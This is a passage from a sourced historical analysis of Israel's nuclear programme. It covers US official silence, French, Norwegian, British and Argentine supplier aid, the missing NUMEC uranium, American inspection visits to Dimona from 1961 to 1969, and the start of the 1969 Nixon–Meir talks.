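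American critics worry most about how the silence has affected their own government. Burr and colleagues describe an Energy Department classification bulletin under which current and former government employees risk discipline or dismissal if they publicly acknowledge Israel's nuclear weapons. After the CIA's review board approved Lawless's book on his work against proliferation, the Pentagon demanded that he delete the book's references to Israel's nuclear programme. The Pentagon also blacked out every mention of the programme in a 60-year-old memorandum about possible regional disarmament talks, although American diplomats wrote it before Israel had a weapon.

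Burr and colleagues think the rule also hinders planning. In January 2024, Sokolski's research centre held an unclassified war game in which Israel fired 51 nuclear weapons at Iran in two attacks and Iran fired one back. None of the participants felt able to say how much damage the strikes would do, or whether Washington, Moscow or Beijing would enter the war. Burr and colleagues want American and Israeli officials to study such questions with outside experts, but the rule prevents them from doing so openly. Officials may still understand these questions, because people with clearances can hold classified war games.

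Gilinsky and Sokolski (2021), in *Biden Should End U.S. Hypocrisy on Israeli Nukes*, make the more serious charge that Washington stopped following the evidence. They accuse it of overlooking Israeli violations of nuclear-related laws, some of them inside the United States, and of covering up what they consider an almost certain Israeli nuclear test in 1979. To prove this, historians would need to show that officials closed investigations or changed findings because the evidence pointed to Israel. Public silence is not enough, because officials may discuss privately what they won't say in public, as Kissinger did in his frank 1969 memorandum on the arsenal.

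The harm to public knowledge is easier to see. The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Why Won’t Biden — and Others — Admit Israel Has Nuclear Weapons?* cites polling by Shibley Telhami of the University of Maryland in which barely half of Americans knew that Israel has nuclear weapons, and more believed that Iran has them. Official silence is probably one reason, though newspapers have reported on Israel's arsenal for decades.

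Critics add that the United States loses support when it accuses others while staying silent about Israel's arsenal. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2006 that many developing countries resisted holding Iran to account while Israel was excused. At the 2010 review conference, members agreed on a document that named Israel but not Iran, which The New York Review of Books described as awkward for President Barack Obama. In 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement nominated Iran as one of the review conference's 35 vice-presidents over American objections (Sethi, 2026, *Iran At NPT RevCon 2026*). When the United States accused Iran of non-compliance, Iran's delegate called for the same standard for everyone (The Jerusalem Post, 2026).

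But part of the delegate's complaint was about America's own arsenal and disarmament record, so the United States would be accused of hypocrisy even if Israel had no bomb. It can also still find support against Iran. In September 2026 it joined Britain, France and Germany in bringing a resolution on Iran's safeguards obligations to the IAEA's board. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) lists 13 co-sponsors, including Chile and Peru, which belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, but none from Africa or the Middle East.

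The UAE told the 2026 review conference that Iran's election as a vice-president harmed the conference's credibility. But the disarmament group WILPF (2026) reports that the UAE was also accusing Iran of attacking its neighbours, which gave the UAE its own strong reason to side with Washington. To show that tolerance of Israel weakened enforcement, critics need cases in which a government withheld support it would otherwise have given, because a government that already opposed the American position could cite Israel without having changed its mind.

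### Where the two cases disagree

Critics and defenders of tolerance disagree on these questions of fact:

- Could suppliers or American visitors to Dimona have stopped the programme before Israel had a bomb? If not, Washington gave up less by tolerating it.
- What did Israel promise in 1969, and did it accept limits that it would otherwise have rejected?
- Did American officials suppress or distort evidence to protect the arrangement, especially after the 1979 flash?
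- Did public evidence such as Vanunu's change how other governments behaved? If it changed little, official acknowledgement might be less dangerous than defenders fear.
- Did Israel's neighbours seek nuclear weapons because of its arsenal, and would an open declaration have made them try harder?
- Did attacks on nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran delay weapons programmes, or strengthen the case for building a bomb outside the treaty?
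- Have NPT members refused agreements or inspections that they would have accepted if Israel had disarmed or Washington had pressed it to?
- Could the United States acknowledge the arsenal now without setting off the reactions that Kissinger feared in 1969?

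## Could suppliers have stopped the programme? French and Norwegian aid to Dimona

To make a plutonium bomb, Israel needed a reactor, a reprocessing plant, a weapon design, natural uranium and heavy water. France provided the first three, according to *Heavy Water Cheaters* (Foreign Policy, 1987), an article by the director of the Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns for stricter nuclear export controls. Israel tried extracting uranium from phosphate rock in the Negev but found it too expensive, and its scientists made only laboratory quantities of heavy water.

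In July 1956 Ernst David Bergmann, the chairman of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, also asked the United States for help with a 10-megawatt heavy-water reactor. American officials replied that a reactor able to make plutonium would need stricter safeguards than the two countries' existing agreement contained, and Israel dropped the request, according to Cohen and Burr's *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (2015). It accepted only the small American research reactor at Soreq. Israel also pulled out of a uranium purchase from South Africa when Pretoria asked for safeguards, according to Jones's *How Britain Helped Israel Make Its A Bomb*. Such conditions could not stop the programme while another supplier was willing to sell without them.

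### The French reactor and reprocessing plant

Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956, and France wanted Israel's help against President Nasser. In September the French and Israeli atomic energy commissions agreed in principle on a small research reactor. French leaders approved it in late October at Sèvres, near Paris, during the secret talks where Britain, France and Israel planned their attack on Egypt. This first deal did not include a reprocessing plant.

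The Soviet Union threatened all three countries with nuclear weapons during the attack. The threat strengthened France's resolve to build its own bomb, and French leaders agreed to help Israel do the same. Over the next year Shimon Peres negotiated for a much larger reactor, comparable to G-1, the reactor at Marcoule that made plutonium for the French military.

The French government fell before Peres had its final consent. According to the Center for Israel Education, Prime Minister Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury signed the letter of approval on 1 October 1957, the day parliament voted him out, and dated it 30 September to make it valid. Cohen and Burr give both 3 and 30 October as the date Peres signed the agreement itself. The agreement restricted the reactor to peaceful use, but the French politicians who approved it understood that they were helping Israel build a military deterrent, which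 the peaceful wording allowed France to deny.

Israel gave the reactor's power as 24 megawatts. The French journalist Pierre Péan, who had seen the official French files, reported in 1982 that its cooling circuits were two to three times larger than a 24-megawatt reactor needed. Larger circuits would allow operators to run the reactor at higher power and so produce more plutonium. Others who knew something of the project also gave higher figures. A Norwegian official wrote of 40 megawatts in 1957, and Henry Gomberg, an American nuclear engineer who visited Israel in 1960, estimated 250. Gomberg's figure was probably too high, but Mordechai Vanunu's evidence in 1986 also pointed to a reactor well above its stated power.

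Israel obtained its underground reprocessing plant through a separate contract with the French company Saint-Gobain. Francis Perrin, the scientific head of France's atomic energy commission from 1951 to 1970, later confirmed that France had helped build the plant and cooperated with Israel on weapon design.

Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, tried to end this aid in 1960. After months of negotiation, the two governments agreed in November that the reactor could go ahead if Israel promised not to make nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The French state withdrew, but Saint-Gobain kept working under its contract, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. The compromise therefore spared the plutonium extraction plant, the part of the project with the fewest peaceful uses. In December, de Gaulle's foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told the US secretary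 of state that France would take back any plutonium the reactor produced. If France and Israel had meant to keep that promise, Israel would have had little reason to build the extraction plant.

### Norway's heavy water and Britain's part in the sale

Dimona, a 24-megawatt reactor, needed about 18 tonnes of heavy water to start. *Heavy Water Cheaters* bases this figure on India's heavy-water reactors, which needed about three-quarters of a tonne per megawatt. Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian company, was the only producer outside the United States with heavy water to sell. It withdrew from a proposed sale because it feared losing Arab customers for its fertiliser, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Film shows how Israel got heavy water from Norway*.

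Another Norwegian company, Noratom, avoided applying for a Norwegian export licence by selling Israel heavy water that was already in Britain. Britain had bought the heavy water from Norway for its own weapons programme and no longer needed it. On paper, Noratom bought back 20 tonnes and sold them to Israel, but the cargo went straight from Britain. British officials allowed the first shipment in June 1959 and the second in June 1960.

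Jones, a BBC producer who obtained the British files, argues that Noratom was only a broker, paid a 2 per cent commission. British and Israeli delegations sat in adjacent rooms while Noratom carried the contracts between them. Israel paid about £1 million; The Washington Times (2005) gives the figure as about $2.7 million. Britain asked for no promise of peaceful use, because a Foreign Office official, Donald Cape, thought it would be "overzealous" to insist on one. He also preferred not to tell the Americans.

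In 2005 the British minister Kim Howells said that Britain had only sold surplus heavy water back to Norway. But Dawn's *Papers reveal UK's N-aid to Israel* (2005) cites a British intelligence report from March 1961 that described negotiations through which the water "ultimately passed into Israeli hands". Cape later said that nobody had suspected Israel of wanting a bomb, but his own letters from March 1959 show that the Foreign Office knew the CIA expected Israel to try for one.

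Norway did attach conditions. Gunnar Randers, who ran its atomic energy institute and was a close friend of Bergmann, was willing to be flexible, but the Foreign Ministry insisted on safeguards. On 25 February 1959 the two governments exchanged documents in which Israel promised peaceful use and accepted inspection. The US Atomic Energy Commission's *Memorandum of Conversation with Norwegian Foreign Ministry* (1959) records a Norwegian official describing the inspection right to an American visitor that June, and the American embassy later obtained a copy of the agreement with the inspection clause in it. This contemporary evidence contradicts a Ynetnews report that the deal ruled out Norwegian supervision.

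Dimona probably could not have started without the Norwegian heavy water. The United States sold Israel 3.9 tonnes in 1963, and France reportedly sent about four tonnes in secret, but together these were less than half of what the reactor needed. *Heavy Water Cheaters* suggests that France may have promised a full load, because sellers of such reactors normally include the heavy water. A full load would have made the Norwegian sale unnecessary, but France would have had to break its promises to the United States and Norway not to re-export their heavy water, and there is little evidence of a large French delivery.

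### How the Norwegian safeguard lapsed

Israel promised Norway in writing that it would use the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, and Norway had the right to check, but the heavy water helped make plutonium for bombs.

1. Norway had the right to inspect but made no routine visits. Its officials checked the heavy water once, in April 1961, before Israel loaded it into the reactor. At that point there was no plutonium to find. Wisconsin Project's *A Heavy Water Whitewash* also dates the last inspection to 1961, two years before the reactor started.
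2. The seller had reasons not to ask again. Norway was protecting its fertiliser business in Egypt and its reputation as an honest broker in the Middle East. Both governments kept the sale secret, so Norway's parliament and press could not ask either.
3. The penalty lost most of its force on delivery. Norway could terminate the sale if Israel broke the safeguards terms, and the Wisconsin Project argued that it could also demand the heavy water back. Before 1963 this could have kept the reactor from running. Afterwards Israel could have returned every drop and still kept the plutonium.
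4. Israel's protector did not keep up the pressure. In December 1960 Washington asked Norway to make full use of its safeguards rights, which may have prompted the check four months later. But there is no sign that it pressed Norway to inspect again once the reactor was running.

The United States did not watch its own heavy water much more closely. Israel had promised to use the 3.9 tonnes it received peacefully and accept international inspection, but IAEA officials admitted they hardly inspected heavy water until the late 1970s. American shipping records listed the delivery under a facility code that first stood for Dimona and later for a technical university in Haifa.

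#### Norway asks to look, 1986 to 1990

In November 1986, a month after Vanunu's revelations, the Wisconsin Project publicised Norway's right to inspect. The Norwegian Foreign Ministry replied that, as far as it knew, Israel was using the heavy water peacefully. After further press coverage in Norway, the government asked Israel in February 1987 to let in the IAEA. Peres, by then foreign minister, told Prime Minister Gro Harlem Brundtland in April that Israel refused (JTA's *Israel Rejects Request* (1987)). Israel argued that nobody could tell Norwegian heavy water from other stocks and that the IAEA was biased against it. A Norwegian technical team travelled to Israel in October, but Israel did not let it inspect anything.

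The Wisconsin Project's *Israeli A-Bombs and Norwegian Heavy Water* gives the fullest account of what followed, though its author was campaigning in the dispute. In April 1988 Israel offered to show Norway about nine tonnes of heavy water, somewhere other than Dimona, without guaranteeing that it was Norwegian. Negotiators initialled the deal in June. It collapsed when Kåre Willoch, who chaired the parliament's foreign relations committee, refused to give up Norway's right to find out what had happened. Later that year Norway stopped exporting heavy water. American officials said throughout that they supported Norway "in principle", but that nobody had officially asked them to get involved.

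In April 1990 Israel agreed to sell 10.5 tonnes of heavy water back to Norway rather than allow an inspection, and the sale ended Norway's right to inspect. Israel had received 21 tonnes, including one shipped in 1970, and said that operating losses explained the difference. That would mean Dimona had lost about 2.5 per cent of its heavy water each year since 1963. The Wisconsin Project put normal losses at 0.5 per cent a year, which would have left about 18.5 tonnes. Israel's own figures are also hard to reconcile, since it had said in 1988 that only nine tonnes remained.

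### Argentine uranium

France tried to regain control in 1963 by restricting Dimona's fuel. In January 1964 a French official told American diplomats that the reactor could run for only a few weeks without more uranium. France offered to resume supplies if Israel bought from nobody else, but Israel refused. The original agreement required Israel to return used French fuel but did not forbid it to use uranium from other countries. France blocked one such purchase, from Gabon, by buying the uranium itself, according to the National Security Archive's *The Israel-Argentina Yellowcake Connection* (2013).

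Argentina sold Israel six tonnes of yellowcake, the uranium concentrate used to make reactor fuel, through two West German companies in 1960, and another ten tonnes in 1962. In 1963 it agreed to supply 80 to 100 tonnes over about three years. Canadian analysts estimated that Dimona would need 16 to 20 tonnes a year to make weapons-grade plutonium steadily, so 100 tonnes would have lasted at least five years.

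Argentina sold uranium to Israel under a decree that limited it to peaceful use but required no reports or inspections. Admiral Oscar Quihillalt, the head of Argentina's atomic energy commission, told American diplomats that safeguards on natural uranium were impractical and that other countries sold it without them. Canadian intelligence had discovered the deal by spring 1964 but hesitated to tell Washington, which had refused to share the findings of a recent American visit to Dimona. The United States complained to Argentina that October. Quihillalt eventually said Argentina would put safeguards on future sales, but the deal with Israel stood. In May 1966 American officials still did not know where the uranium was (US Department of State's *Israeli Purchase of Argentine Uranium* (1966)).

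### The missing uranium at NUMEC

Israel may also have obtained highly enriched uranium from a factory in Apollo, Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made reactor fuel there, partly from uranium leased from the US government.

By early 1966 government auditors had established that 178 kilograms of uranium-235 were missing from the NUMEC plant. Processing losses could not explain 93.8 kilograms of this, nearly enough for four weapons by the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kilograms each. The total shortfall reached 269 kilograms within three years and 337 after a later owner took the plant out of service. These totals include ordinary losses, so they do not measure theft. NUMEC paid for the missing material. Government officials acknowledged internally that their accounting system depended on honesty and might not reveal a deliberate diversion.

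The claim that the uranium went to Israel is an inference, and Mattson sets out the evidence for it in *The NUMEC Affair*. NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, had frequent contact with Israeli officials, and four Israelis with intelligence ties visited the plant in September 1968. A former employee told the FBI in 1980 that one night in 1965 he had seen armed strangers loading canisters and had also seen shipping papers for Israel. CIA officers reportedly found enriched uranium near Dimona that came from a plant in Portsmouth, Ohio. Mattson argues that it was 97.7 per cent enriched, a grade made only for US Navy fuel, which NUMEC processed. The uranium that Washington had legally sent to Israel was 93 per cent enriched.

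The Portsmouth match would be close to proof, but the CIA has not released the laboratory results. The 1968 visit came years after the main loss, and the employee gave his account 15 years after the event. Shapiro denied any diversion, and prosecutors never charged him. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, wrote in 1977 that for every piece of evidence supporting one conclusion, another supported the opposite. In *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*, Gilinsky considers Israel guilty beyond reasonable doubt. Mattson's own phrase, "strong but not incontrovertible", describes the released evidence better.

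### When was it too late?

In 1956 or 1957, France could almost certainly have prevented Dimona from being built. Israel had no other source that would supply a large reactor and a reprocessing plant without strict safeguards. Israeli planners saw Norway as a possible fallback, but the Norwegian Foreign Ministry insisted on inspection rights even for heavy water.

Suppliers probably could have stopped the programme until about the end of 1960. Cohen and Burr think American pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project if Washington had discovered Dimona a year or two earlier. Washington had a chance to act in June 1959, when a Norwegian official told an American visitor about the heavy-water sale. The first shipment left Britain that month and the second a year later, so a quick American protest might have stopped at least one of them. But the memorandum of the conversation got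 lost among mid-level officials, and senior officials did not see it until December 1960.

It is less certain that France would have yielded to American pressure. De Gaulle wanted to end the aid but settled for a compromise, though he was not under such pressure at the time. If he had also made Saint-Gobain stop work, Israel would have had a reactor but no finished plant to extract its plutonium. Historians cannot settle whether France would have yielded while Israel keeps its nuclear archive sealed and France restricts its own records.

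Norway had one more chance to act between 1961 and 1963. Prime Minister Ben-Gurion told the Americans in January 1961 that Israel would not accept international inspection until all countries' reactors were treated equally. Norway could have responded by asking for regular access or for the return of its heavy water before the reactor started. Israel might have refused, but Norway would then have known two years before the reactor ran that it could not enforce its safeguards.

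Once the reactor was running, in late 1963 by most accounts, suppliers could only slow the programme. Uranium was much easier to replace than a reactor or heavy water, and by June 1965 British officials estimated that Israel had bought 190 tonnes. A British intelligence official had already judged that ending all French help would merely delay Israel. If uranium from NUMEC did reach Israel, even a successful fuel embargo might not have prevented a first bomb.

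According to Péan, Israel had separated enough plutonium for a weapon by 1966 or 1967, and no supplier could undo that. In 1968 Israel secretly diverted another 200 tonnes of uranium from Europe. A better export system might have prevented this theft, but by then that would only have limited the size of the arsenal.

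## Could visits have exposed the programme? American teams at Dimona, 1961 to 1969

By 1961 foreign suppliers had delivered or promised most of what Dimona needed, but Washington could still try to find out what the site was for while pressure on Israel might work. It sent scientists there eight times between 1961 and 1969. None of them found the underground plant where Israel began separating plutonium around 1966.

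### The late discovery

In September 1960 the American ambassador, Ogden Reid, flew over the Negev by helicopter with Addy Cohen, an Israeli Treasury official. When someone on board asked about a large building site, Cohen said it was a textile plant, according to embassy papers published by the National Security Archive. An official post-mortem in January 1961 attributed American intelligence's three-year delay in noticing the project to poor communication and analysis rather than a lack of evidence, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies.

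On 2 December 1960, the intelligence committee reported that Dimona included a reprocessing plant. Six days later, the CIA estimated that the site might serve several purposes, with plutonium for weapons as at least one major purpose. Yet in every known estimate from 1961 until at least 1967, analysts treated a reprocessing plant as something Israel had not yet decided to build. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* calls this a mystery, unless very few officials ever knew what the committee had found.

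Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament in December 1960 that Dimona was a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science. Its director, Manes Pratt, told American visitors that the site would also train Israelis for a future nuclear power industry.

The first two visitors, Ulysses Staebler and Jesse Croach, came in May 1961 and believed what they were told. Their favourable report helped a meeting between Ben-Gurion and President John F. Kennedy go smoothly later that month. A second visit, in September 1962, lasted only 45 minutes. A cable in Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program* shows that Washington still told other governments in confidence that it had again confirmed the reactor's peaceful purpose.

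### Kennedy's demand and Eshkol's answer

In January 1963 American intelligence analysts estimated that Dimona could soon make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. In April Kennedy asked Ben-Gurion to allow two visits a year, with access to every part of the site and its instruments. In the correspondence, which the National Security Archive (2019) published in full, Ben-Gurion tried to change the subject to a new Arab federation and the danger of another Holocaust. He also asked for a security guarantee. Kennedy kept the visits separate from Israel's security concerns. In May he warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona.

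Ben-Gurion then offered visits like the earlier ones, starting in late 1963 or early 1964. In a State Department memorandum, Brubeck (1963, in *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*) took this to mean annual visits. Kennedy replied with a stricter timetable: a visit that summer, another in June 1964, and one every six months after that. He wanted the first visit to take place before the reactor started, because radiation would then make some sections inaccessible. Ben-Gurion resigned on 16 June, before the ambassador could deliver the letter. Some of his colleagues suspected that Kennedy's pressure had contributed, but a close aide dismissed the idea.

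Kennedy sent nearly the same letter to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, in early July. Eshkol answered about seven weeks later. He agreed to a visit in late 1963, before the reactor started, and accepted regular visits in principle, but he did not commit to two a year. Under Secretary of State George Ball suggested that Kennedy reply as if Eshkol had agreed to everything. Kennedy's reply did not mention the differences, and American officials later wrote about "agreed" six-monthly visits that Israel had never accepted.

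Israel did not keep to the promised date either. The team arrived in January 1964 and learned that the reactor had started on 26 December 1963. The Hebrew website of Israel's atomic energy commission dates the start to July 1963, before Eshkol had replied.

### How the visits worked

| Visit | Team | Time at Dimona | Conditions and findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 1961 | 2 | — | Israel required complete secrecy |
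| September 1962 | — | 45 minutes | Improvised tour |
| 18 January 1964 | 3 | Over 11 hours | No photographs and no copy of the site map |
| 30 January 1965 | 3 | About 10½ hours | Israel refused a Friday start and banned cameras |
| 2 April 1966 | 3 | About 10¾ hours | Team read records and counted some of the uranium |
| April 1967 | — | — | Team reported no reprocessing plant, built or under construction |
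| 1968 | — | A full day, as one member recalled | Team carried a Geiger counter, by the same account |
| 1969 | 3 | A full day, as one member recalled | Israel rejected a fourth member |

Israel controlled the timing of the visits. In autumn 1964 Eshkol asked to postpone the next one until after an election in November 1965. American agencies calculated that in a two-year gap between visits Israel could produce 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for up to two test devices. President Lyndon Johnson insisted on an earlier visit but agreed to skip the one after it. In early December Eshkol chose 30 January 1965, which gave Dimona's staff about eight weeks to prepare.

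The State Department then asked for fixed rules. It wanted at least two days on site, full access to buildings and operating records, independent measurements of the reactor's output, and a check on where any plutonium had gone. Eshkol refused, saying the Americans were guests, not inspectors. Cohen and Burr (2021) write in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans’ Noses* that Washington did not press him.

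The 1965 team's report, which Brown (1965) of the US Atomic Energy Commission forwarded to Congress, shows how that refusal limited the visit. The Americans asked to begin on Friday afternoon, but their escort said too many people would still be at work, so they went on Saturday, the Jewish Sabbath. Their hosts' typed schedule left out two uranium-processing plants and allowed an hour and a half for lunch. The team added both plants and cut lunch to half an hour. Its members sometimes had to break off technical discussions rudely to keep moving, and the Israelis ruled questions about foreign uranium "outside the scope" of the visit. Although they did not see every building, the Americans called the visit a satisfactory basis for judging the site.

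The 1966 team did better. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966), the team described choosing buildings at random and reading what were almost certainly original records. The records showed that Dimona had received 40.96 tonnes of uranium, and the team's tally of records and partial counts came to 40.98. The figures matched closely, but they covered only the uranium that Israel admitted having there, and nobody at Dimona would say where the Argentine uranium had gone.

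Edwin Kintner, an American nuclear engineer on the last two teams, remembered even wider access. In *Phone Interview with Edwin Kintner by Avner Cohen and Marvin Miller* (1994), he said that the director let the teams into locked warehouses on request. One evening Kintner and a colleague climbed 50 or 60 feet down into a waste tank with flashlights and a Geiger counter. They found less radioactivity than reprocessing waste would have produced. Kintner misremembered some dates and colleagues, but his account makes it hard to dismiss the later visits as mere guided tours.

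### What Israel hid

The plant lay a few hundred feet from the reactor, beneath a windowless two-storey building with a canteen, showers, offices and air filters. Its six levels went down about 80 feet. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in *The Samson Option* (1991) that the Israelis bricked over the lifts before foreign visitors arrived. According to Hersh, Floyd Culler, who led several of the American teams, had noted fresh plaster and paint. The 2024 Israeli documentary *The Atom and Me* also describes the walled-off lifts. Hersh's unnamed Israeli sources added that visitors saw a fake control room, built to show the reactor running below its true power.

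The evidence for the plant itself is stronger than the evidence for each trick. Mordechai Vanunu photographed the plant, and the French official Francis Perrin confirmed it. According to a contemporary Israeli record, Eshkol told senior ministers in September 1963, weeks after agreeing to the visits, that he was afraid the Americans would discover the plant while it was being built.

The teams also looked for a smaller plant that the Israelis had disclosed. Ben-Gurion had told Kennedy in 1961 that Israel planned a pilot reprocessing plant, and in 1964 Pratt's staff showed the Americans the empty space for it and said they had put off the work indefinitely. The 1966 team checked the space again, found a room full of stored air filters, and judged it too small for a serious plant. The room was in the Filtration and Decontamination Building, which sounds like the building Hersh described, so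 the Americans may have been standing above the actual reprocessing plant. Historians do not know whether the pilot plant was a deliberate decoy.

The American teams saw some clues. *U.S. Inspection Team Report of Visit to Israeli Atomic Energy Installations* (1964), published by the National Security Archive, noted that the reactor had three cooling circuits but supposedly could use only two at once. The team thought fairly simple changes would allow it to use all three and so run at higher power. The team also learned that Israel planned to produce five or six times as much uranium metal as the reactor needed. The Israelis said that they wanted to be self-sufficient and that suppliers sold no smaller equipment for one of the production steps.

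Other evidence misled the teams. The 1966 report argued that a diversion was less likely because French technicians, who knew the site well, had stayed until the end of 1965. But a French company had supplied the hidden plant.

### Why Kennedy wanted two visits a year

State Department scientists explained in June 1963 that inspectors who came once a year could miss an entire load of fuel going in and coming out. A research reactor would need new fuel about every two years, but one making weapons-grade plutonium would need it about every six months, to limit the plutonium-240.

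The 1966 figures show how much room a long gap left. Fourteen months had passed since the previous visit, and the logs showed the reactor working at only 7.8 per cent of capacity for most of that time. The fuel had produced an average of 433 megawatt-days of heat per tonne of uranium. The core held about 8 tonnes, so at its stated power of 26 megawatts the reactor could have brought a fresh load to that level in about four and a half months:

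8 tonnes × 433 megawatt-days per tonne ÷ 26 megawatts ≈ 133 days

Israel therefore had time to irradiate one secret load, and perhaps two, and then put back the lightly used fuel described in the logs. The 1966 team warned that the Argentine uranium could pass through the reactor undetected between visits as long as the logs showed low use. In its covering letter, the commission conceded a "bare possibility" that Israel had made about 3 kilograms of plutonium since the last visit.

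Visits every six months would have given Israel much less time to irradiate the secret load, remove it and restore the declared fuel. Inspectors might then have found fuel in the core that was too fresh, or used fuel missing from the storage pond. But Israel might still have managed the switch with duplicate fuel, false logs and several weeks' notice, so more frequent visits would have worked only if the teams could also take their own measurements.

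What happened to the used fuel is still disputed. The Israelis told the Americans they would send it back to France. Al Majalla reports that they never did, but reprocessed the core every six months. Kintner remembered an Israeli film of fuel casks going to a French ship, and said the CIA had confirmed a delivery in France. He may have been right about the ship, but the film could not show how much fuel Israel had kept. The 1966 team had proposed a better test, which was to have Americans watch the loading.

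### What the CIA knew and what the teams knew

In a special estimate in May 1963, US intelligence agencies judged that Israel meant to be able to make a few weapons quickly once it decided to. They thought 1966 was the most likely date for a first explosion, but had no evidence of a separation plant. That July, CIA Director John McCone told Kennedy that the first inspection should reveal much about Israel's intentions, and that a separation plant would suggest Israel was seeking weapons. The inspectors in turn relied on the intelligence agencies. In 1966 the team could not tell whether Israel had a second reactor or a chemical plant, so it asked the agencies to watch the whole country for either.

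Culler later told Hersh that CIA photo interpreters had concluded by 1960 that Israel was digging a site for a reprocessing plant, and had tried to measure how much earth was removed. Nobody told him this before he went. Kintner received several days of CIA briefings, with satellite photographs so sharp that he could count roof tiles. Yet he still believed that his first visit was the first technical inspection anyone had made.

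The separation was partly deliberate. The Atomic Energy Commission, which inspected American-supplied reactors abroad, sent other experts to Dimona because it feared that other governments would take its regular inspectors for spies. Algie Wells, a Commission official, warned in 1963 that such visits could not include proper material accounting and so could not rule out military use.

The night before the 1965 visit, a caller phoned the American team's Israeli host at their hotel in Beersheba to warn him that Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, was staying there with two reporters. The host seemed relieved to hear that none of the Americans knew Kissinger. The team found no sign of weapons work at Dimona, but two days after the visit Kissinger told American diplomats in Tel Aviv that Israel was already building nuclear weapons.

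The best chance to combine the two kinds of evidence came in early 1967. Israeli sources told the American embassy that Dimona had a reprocessing plant or was about to complete one, and that Israel was six to eight weeks from a bomb. According to Burr and Cohen's *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (2024), the State Department's intelligence office found some of this plausible and wanted the next team to investigate. The department's Near East bureau was more doubtful. Ambassador Walworth Barbour agreed with the bureau, writing that Dimona did not seem to be "running at full blast" (Jewish Virtual Library, *Lyndon Johnson Administration*).

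It is not known whether the team that visited in April had heard about these reports. The National Security Archive's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967) records the team's unanimous view that there was "no discernible evidence" of an intention to make weapons. About a month later, Israel assembled its first devices.

### Deceived, or unwilling to find out?

Israeli deception explains most of what happened at Dimona itself. The inspectors were capable and looked hard. When Miller told Kintner in 1994 that the plant had been running during his visits, Kintner refused to believe it. He argued that such a plant needs heavy shielding, tanks and chemical stores, and that satellites should have detected the digging.

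Miller gave Kintner another possible explanation, that there was a sort of gentleman's agreement in Washington not to push Israel too hard. The way officials handled Eshkol's refusals gives this some support. American officials also wanted to use the results to reassure President Nasser of Egypt, so a report that found nothing wrong was useful to them even when the visit had been weak.

A government that wanted to stay ignorant could have accepted Eshkol's two-year delay, but Under Secretary Averell Harriman called such a gap potentially "highly dangerous", and Johnson insisted on a visit. The released documents show that officials gave up inspection rights to avoid a quarrel, but not that they steered the teams away from the plant. They are less informative about the final visits, before President Nixon ended the arrangement in 1969. Cohen and Burr call the failure practically unavoidable,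 but they also think a political fight for thorough inspections might have exposed the truth. The second judgement is more convincing, because the failure was close to unavoidable only on the terms Washington had accepted.

The Americans most needed these rights, beginning with the most important:

- Building plans, and permission to check them against the walls and foundations. In 1964 Pratt would not hand over a site map, though he let one American sketch his own. Full construction drawings were the most direct way to find six underground floors.
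- Samples and independent measurements. Reprocessing leaves radioactive traces in filters, drains and dust. Separate readings of the cooling system could have shown the reactor's true power, whatever the control room displayed.
- Short notice and a free choice of day. Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each visit, and the Americans usually came on a day when few people were there to question.
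- Time to come back. The 1964 team wanted two days, a week apart, so that it could compare notes and return to anything odd. Failing that, it wanted two groups working at once.
- Visits every six months, to match the time that a load of fuel would spend making weapons-grade plutonium.
- An account of all the uranium and used fuel in Israel, including the Argentine purchase and any shipments to France.

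## What each side gave in 1969: the Nixon–Meir understanding

While American scientists were still visiting Dimona, Israel was trying to buy F-4 Phantom jets from the United States. France, Israel's main supplier of combat aircraft, had stopped selling to it in 1967. American officials thought the Phantom sale was their last good chance to bring Israel into the NPT. Fifteen months after the two governments argued over the terms, Israel was receiving the jets, had refused the treaty and would admit no more visitors to Dimona.

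### Warnke and Rabin on the word "introduce"

Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence under President Lyndon Johnson, negotiated the sale of the jets in November 1968 with Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador in Washington. Warnke wanted Israel to sign the NPT in return. He also wanted to know what Israel meant by its non-introduction pledge.

According to *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006), Warnke held that a country introduces nuclear weapons by having them, and Rabin answered that it had to both test them and declare them publicly. *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (Burr and Cohen, 2014) gives Rabin's condition as either a test or an official acknowledgement. Israel's pledge not to introduce nuclear weapons would rule out an unannounced test only under the second version.

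Rabin called this his personal view. Warnke said years later that hearing it made him realise Israel already had the bomb. On 5 November, Warnke had told Rabin that Washington had learned facts about the programme that came as a "surprise and shock". Those facts are still classified.

Johnson ordered Warnke to back off. In the letters that completed the sale, each government kept its own definition of "introduce", and Israel promised not to use the Phantoms for nuclear missions. Johnson had retreated similarly before. According to Jeremy Salt, a critic of American policy, Johnson seemed to agree in 1965 that Israel should accept international supervision in return for American tanks, but then dropped the condition.

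### Nixon's officials favour pressure

Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 with little enthusiasm for the NPT. According to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), his White House told government agencies on 5 February that he would ratify the treaty but that they must not plan to press other countries to join. Henry Kissinger told two of his staff who lobbied him for the treaty that any country with serious security problems would try to get the bomb and that Washington should not interfere.

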